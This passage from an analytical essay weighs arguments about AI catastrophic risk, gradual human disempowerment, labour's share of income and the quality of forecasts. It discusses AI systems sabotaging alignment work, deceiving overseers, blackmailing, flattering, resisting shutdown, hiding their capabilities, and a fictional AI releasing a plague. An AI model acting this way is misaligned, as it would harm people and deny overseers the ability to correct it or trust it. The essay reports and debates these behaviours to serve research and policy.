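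The post accepts that this could happen gradually, without anyone plotting a coup, and sketches what it presents as the most plausible way for everyone to lose. Some twenty leading AI companies compete to sell slightly misaligned systems, and buyers come to believe that an AI may pursue its own aims some of the time, or even has a right to. People who object use AI less, so they become poorer than those who don't. But the post argues that AI is unlikely to stay slightly misaligned for long with millions of copies working on alignment, because they would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

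Ordinary citizens might do better if each had an AI to represent them, as Kulveit and colleagues also suggest. Such an AI would have to know what its citizen wanted. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested something similar using a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Researchers created 498 artificial panellists for each of several language models, based on real members' survey records. Among the artificial panellists who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% on the real panel. Letting them debate did not reliably bring their views closer to the real panel's.

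These AIs had to guess from details such as age, occupation and party, whereas a personal representative could ask. But rich people would probably have more and better representatives. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that AI agents could help a residents' group draft a policy and run a campaign, or help a wealthy lobby swamp a public consultation with submissions.

Someone might also ask whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all if it decides better than people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a useful test. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence *and* have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on machines isn't enough by itself. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights clearly hasn't permanently disempowered its residents, because the council can bring back the old system next month. People in the imaginary country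 aren't permanently disempowered at first, but at some point they become so, possibly without anyone there noticing.

### Resistance while it still works

A gradual process gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most of the work on this problem until later, when people will understand it better and have AI to help. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says that stories of gradual decline include every process that makes matters worse but almost none of the ways people would resist. He expects protest, political movements and perhaps serious conflict long before AI can replace everyone.

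Jedlička is right that resistance deserves a larger place in these scenarios. They already include some, since Christiano expects popular movements for reform that don't know what to aim at, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest harder. Jedlička's own picture isn't very comforting either, because he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. But if he is right about the timing, people would resist while strikes and votes still worked.

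One objection is that economic pressure is too slow to be the main danger. A small group could use AI to take a country by coup in days, and well-targeted propaganda could win an election in months, so perhaps governments should worry about those first. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* ranks AI-assisted coups as the more serious threat. But economic automation could also make coups easier, because people who seized power would not need workers to run automated power stations or officials to run automated ministries. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as Germany's leader, but he gave up within four days, after workers began a general strike and officials refused to carry out his orders.

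Drago and Laine give a much older example of how the need for people affects who rules. Bronze was scarce, so Bronze Age rulers could equip only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and economic inequality fell. They worry that AI could be more like bronze and concentrate power in a small elite.

### Labour's share of income in 2026

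If economies were starting to need people less, it might show up in *labour's share of income*, the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that this share had stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Other measures look less stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the lowest figure on record. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. Its figure for the third quarter of 2026 puts the year on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

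AI is probably not the main reason workers' share of US national income has fallen. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the bureau's measure stood at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record income, according to *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026).

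The fall has also been slow. From late 1960 to mid-2026 the bureau's figure dropped by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would take about 260 years to reach zero. Americans kept the right to vote throughout. Labour's share measures what workers earn, which affects their political power but isn't the same thing.

People may also lose influence over work that they are still paid to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If a lawyer approves whatever her AI drafts, her firm may win clients from more careful rivals even though the drafts no longer reflect her judgement. She would have lost influence over her work, but her salary would still count towards labour's share of income.

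A slow decline so far does not mean that the rest will be slow. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of how companies combine people and machines, does not cover political power, but it shows two ways that people could lose their jobs. If each company employs a mixture, people's share of the work shrinks gradually as AI improves. If some companies use only people and others use only machines, little changes until the machine-only companies' costs fall slightly below those of the people-only companies. Then every people-only company can go out of business at once. If people-only companies make a product for $100, a fall in their rivals' costs from $101 to $99 could be enough.

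## What must an argument about catastrophic risk show?

Tyler Cowen would like someone to model human extinction as formally as economists model companies that replace their staff. On EconTalk in 2023, he compared AI with Covid and climate change, where sceptics can examine the models, dispute their assumptions and check their results against data. He could find nothing similar for AI, and he invited those who fear it to "join the discourse of science".

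### Can anyone model the end of the world?

Cowen made a more specific request in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection probably does favour AIs, and put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen wanted a model that also accounted for two factors. First, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs should initially evolve to be pleasing. Second, people can write contracts that reward AIs for good results, as they do with employees they can't watch all day.

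Both additions are reasonable, but Cowen himself expects them to hold only for a while. A model that included them would begin with a safe period, and the dispute would be about what ended it. Someone in the forum discussion *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* built a similar model, a simulation in which AIs' alignment improves at first, then rapidly worsens once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The modeller sent it to Cowen, who reportedly thought it was cool but not evidence.

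That verdict was fair, because the modeller had to choose how fast deception and oversight would improve. The model of a market in which an AI can kill the other traders has the same weakness, and so does Jones's model of growth and extinction. We can use such models to work out what follows from their inputs, but not to check whether the inputs are correct.

Physicists once settled a question like this by calculation. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, those at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by fusing its nitrogen. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) recounts that they found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody knows comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI will have after training.

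Another participant in the forum discussion imagined asking, ten million years ago, for a model of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. No trend would have pointed to danger, and a modeller who included the invention of weapons would have seemed to be making things up. So the lack of a model doesn't mean there is no danger. But the example relies on hindsight, since someone could have told a similar story about almost any other animal.

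In a more useful reply, a participant asked for a model of just one part of the argument, recursive self-improvement. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, so their number grows faster and faster. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, can also compile its own code and come out slightly faster, but nobody expects it to keep speeding up without limit. The outcome depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. If every round improves a system by 10%, fifty rounds make it 117 times as good. If the first round brings 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The participant offered $300 for a model that predicts which pattern AI will follow, and warned that a model might need more work if it implied that AI should have destroyed us in 1982.

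This part of the argument has become easier to check since then. METR has estimated how fast Anthropic's AI models are improving, which is the kind of measurement such a model needs, but one year of data from one company can't show where the gains will level off.

People can also disagree about how to handle uncertain inputs. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, for a contest whose organisers had a range of 7% to 35% in mind. The result depends partly on the method of averaging. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The simple average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates uses by default, gives about 1%. The geometric mean may be a good way to combine experts' opinions, but someone deciding whether to take the risk should use the simple average. If half of all planes had a 10% chance of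 crashing and the rest 0.1%, a passenger who couldn't tell them apart would have about a 5% chance of dying.

### Predictions that could fail

Barnett and colleagues ask for less than Cowen does. They want a theory that makes some prediction about AI that can be checked before it kills everyone. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and hardly anyone catches it plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training taught the models to act friendly, so their friendliness is weak evidence about the models' goals. Barnett and colleagues think one could dismiss anyone's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

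The comparison is unfair in one way. We trust the cookies because people have shared food for thousands of years and very rarely poisoned each other. We have no such record for AIs capable of taking over.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals if a model with bad goals would imitate it well. Suppose a model is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and it passes ten tests that a good model would always pass. If a bad model would also always pass, you have learned nothing about the model's goals. If a bad model would have an independent 10% chance of failing each test, the chance that this model is bad falls from 50% to 26%. Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on something like the second case, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect something closer to the first.

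Defenders of the doom argument also reply that "AI will be fine" is as untested as "AI will kill us", because if two theories agree about everything that will happen before superintelligence, no earlier observation can favour either of them. That is correct, but it doesn't justify confidence in either theory. Saying only that nobody knows requires much less justification than being 99% sure of doom. Anyone who understands minds well enough to be that sure should be able to predict more about today's models than other people can.

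Both sides have made some predictions about what AI would be able to do. MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, said that intelligence could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician working with AI has now done. But the post set no deadline, and plenty of people who don't expect a catastrophe would have agreed with it. Sceptics have sometimes made riskier predictions. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) reminds Pinker of a 2022 debate about models that couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to get past such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. A year later, Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. Pinker deserves some credit for making predictions that could turn out wrong. Their failure is evidence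 against his view of AI's capabilities, but it has little bearing on what goals AI will have.

### A test of two theories

Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives models strange goals, while Barnett and colleagues think the misbehaviour seen so far looks human. Applied to today's models, the two theories lead to roughly these expectations:

| Behaviour | If training produces strange goals | If models pick up human motives |
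|---|---|---|
| Friendliness in everyday use | Yes, because training rewarded it | Yes, because most people are friendly |
| Blackmail, cheating and flattery | Sometimes | Sometimes, because people do all three |
| Harmful acts that no human would think of | Fairly often in unfamiliar situations | Rarely |
| Resistance to shutdown in a model that has never read about anything like it | Yes, if it has learned to pursue goals | Rarely |

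Most of the evidence so far belongs in the first two rows, so both sides can cite it. The third row leads to disputes about what counts as human that are hard to settle, but researchers could test the last row.

Researchers could test why models might resist shutdown by training four that differ in only two ways. Two would train on ordinary text, and two on text without any stories of AIs or people fighting to stay alive. One model from each pair would then get a lot of extra training on long tasks, but no reward for avoiding shutdown. If models learn to resist shutdown from stories, as Anthropic believes they learned to blackmail, the two trained on the stories should resist. If they resist because shutdown would stop them from reaching a goal, the two with extra task training should resist, including the one trained without the stories.

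The experiment would be difficult, because people constantly write about wanting to live and a model might realise that the shutdown wasn't real. It also wouldn't show what a superintelligence would do. But Barnett and colleagues would have trouble explaining the result if the model with extra task training and no stories resisted strongly, as would Yudkowsky and Soares if it never resisted, however long the tasks became.

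### How good are the probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. Their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers' accidents. The second is to reason from a theory of how the event would happen. Sherlock Holmes can give exact odds of catching a thief because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened and nobody has a theory of how it would. The third way is to trust the forecaster's judgement.

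Forecasters' estimates vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters spend months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The institute reported that few people had changed their minds.

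Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet if the two answered different sets of questions about events of every likelihood, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better, even under the logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

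A better test would make the problem much smaller. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, one or two thousand questions would usually be enough. But a forecaster who was good at judging rare floods and coups might not be good at judging AI.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly objects that no record can show that a 30% estimate of the chance of doom is wrong, because either outcome is compatible with it. By contrast, in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the parish registers would have exposed the mistake. The essay still presents AI risk as deserving attention, but recommends that researchers test narrower claims, such as whether a model that passes a safety test behaves differently when conditions change.

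In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research might show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where they think the uncertainty comes mostly from chance and more observation would not remove it.

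AI Futures replies that nuclear war isn't so different. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and a single unknown fact, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change them a great deal. The group also cites Cowen's column of 3 March 2020, in which he described "base-raters", who doubted the worst forecasts about Covid because most of the world usually doesn't change very quickly, and "growthers", who extrapolated from the spread in Wuhan. He wasn't sure who was right, but he was growing more concerned. AI Futures thinks people who dismiss speculative risks make the base-raters' mistake and treat great uncertainty as if it meant safety.

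Covid is a convenient example for AI Futures to choose, as the group partly concedes when it mentions the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Covid also came with daily case counts, and there has never been comparable data for the AI argument. But AI Futures is right that calling a risk speculative doesn't make it small. If research could show that the risk is zero, that is a good reason to do the research.

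### When the exact number doesn't matter

A government doesn't need a precise probability for every decision. It needs to know whether the risk is high enough to make a particular policy worthwhile. Suppose a country has 340 million people and a GDP of $34 trillion, and values each life at $10 million. Extinction would then cost it $3,400 trillion. If a policy would prevent one in every hundred such catastrophes, it is worth its cost when

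probability × 1% × $3,400 trillion > cost

| Cost of the policy | Worthwhile if the risk is above | At 0.38% (median superforecaster) | At 3% (median expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (0.1% of GDP) | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $340 billion (1% of GDP) | 1% | No | Yes |
| $3.4 trillion (10% of GDP) | 10% | No | No |

The eightfold disagreement between superforecasters and experts changes only the middle row. The thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. For example, if the policy prevented only one catastrophe in a thousand, every threshold would be ten times as high. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive policies and much weaker against cheap ones that would be worthwhile on almost anyone's estimate of the risk.

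### Agreeing about the direction

Williams, a sceptic, reaches a similar view. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. Williams doubts all three, partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and crazy things rarely happen.

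But he thinks responsible sceptics have to accept how fast AI is improving, and can't assume that human minds contain something no machine could copy. He knows of no conclusive argument against the three predictions, only reasons to expect slower and less even progress. He therefore thinks sceptics must allow that they could be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. A sceptic can sensibly start with a low prior, but should raise it when people whose view seems crazy keep making better forecasts.

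None of the three predictions is about what AIs will want. A sceptic could accept the direction, and even the speed, of AI progress and still think that developers will build AIs that do as people ask. That forecasters were right about mathematics doesn't show that they are right about AIs' motives.

### Unproven or unlikely?

Showing that a catastrophe is unproven doesn't show that it is unlikely, though sceptics often draw that conclusion. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and don't know if they are possible. If so, superintelligence is unproven, but that isn't enough to call it a fairy tale. Newport adds that many key innovations are missing and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He may be right, but we can't be sure how many innovations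 are missing if we don't know how to build these machines.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find similar gaps in three arguments that sceptics make in the media. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Even if talk of extinction did distract people, that would only show that the talk has a drawback, because a real danger could distract them too.

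Another argument is that AI is dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or malicious, so society should work on those faults and needn't study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every mistake with AI counts as a human failing, the claim is true but useless. Finding out which kinds of carelessness matter most would still require studying how a takeover might happen.

The remaining argument is that people will have many chances to prevent a catastrophe. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one", and others point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues think the best chance comes before anyone builds a superintelligence, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute, where Risto Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company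 paused.

They are less convincing about what happens afterwards. They infer that a superintelligence would be so good at persuasion and planning that it could probably get round any attempt to shut it down. They are probably right about an AI that capable, but the first dangerous AI might be much weaker, and Kraus describes defences that could work against it. Cheap language models could check its messages for signs of a plot, and biology laboratories could tighten their security.

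Kraus, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't proved their case either. Kraus leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, all of which are very hard to get right. Kraus points out that people can choose comparisons to suit either side. For instance, nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas the predecessors of superhuman AI have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

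Kraus examines the events leading up to the catastrophe in the book's story about an AI called Sable, which can prove the Riemann hypothesis as soon as it finishes training. Its makers do no real safety testing, and when it starts a plague, nobody suspects an AI. In December 2025, Kraus thought this was implausible. When AI helped to prove the hypothesis eleven months later, METR's staff had just spent eleven weeks inside the company that built the AI. The world was clearly paying more attention than it does in the story, but this is weak evidence about the book's thesis because the story was never a forecast.

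Kraus thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory, and he doesn't conclude that the danger is small. He also thinks that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. Refuting an argument for doom should return people to the probability of doom they would have assigned without it, which for most won't be zero.

### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor would treat restrictions on AI more like restrictions on books than restrictions on medicines. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, but novelists don't have to show that a book is harmless. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open models, for example, would burden many people who don't share the fear behind it.

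But the belief that superintelligence will be safe is also controversial, and a company that acts on it exposes everyone to the risk without their consent. AI Futures adds that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their standard consistently, since they worry that AI will erode social trust even though nobody has a precise model of that either.

Waiting for proof can do harm. AI Futures points out that doctors overprescribed antibiotics for decades, and some bacteria now resist almost all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that with AI, the proof might come too late to be of any use. Acting early can also do harm. A long pause could delay medicines that would have saved lives, and strict licensing could leave a few companies in control of the technology.

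The burden of proof should depend on what someone wants to do. Anyone who wants to stop AI development worldwide for decades needs a strong argument that the danger is large, and anyone who wants to build a superintelligence soon needs a strong argument that it is small. Rules that require outside testing or the reporting of dangerous incidents need much less justification, because governments can repeal them if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

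Cosmos Institute points out that governments already prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can start with the cheapest reversible measures and wait for observable milestones before committing more. With AI, waiting works only if the milestones come before the danger, and a model that hid its abilities could delay them. Governments could also be tempted to move a milestone once a popular product reached it.

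They could make that harder by writing the rule in advance. A government might decide now that if a company's models keep resisting shutdown after being trained not to, the company may not train a more capable model until outside evaluators have found the cause. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to fix such faults, so on their view the rule should burden companies very little.
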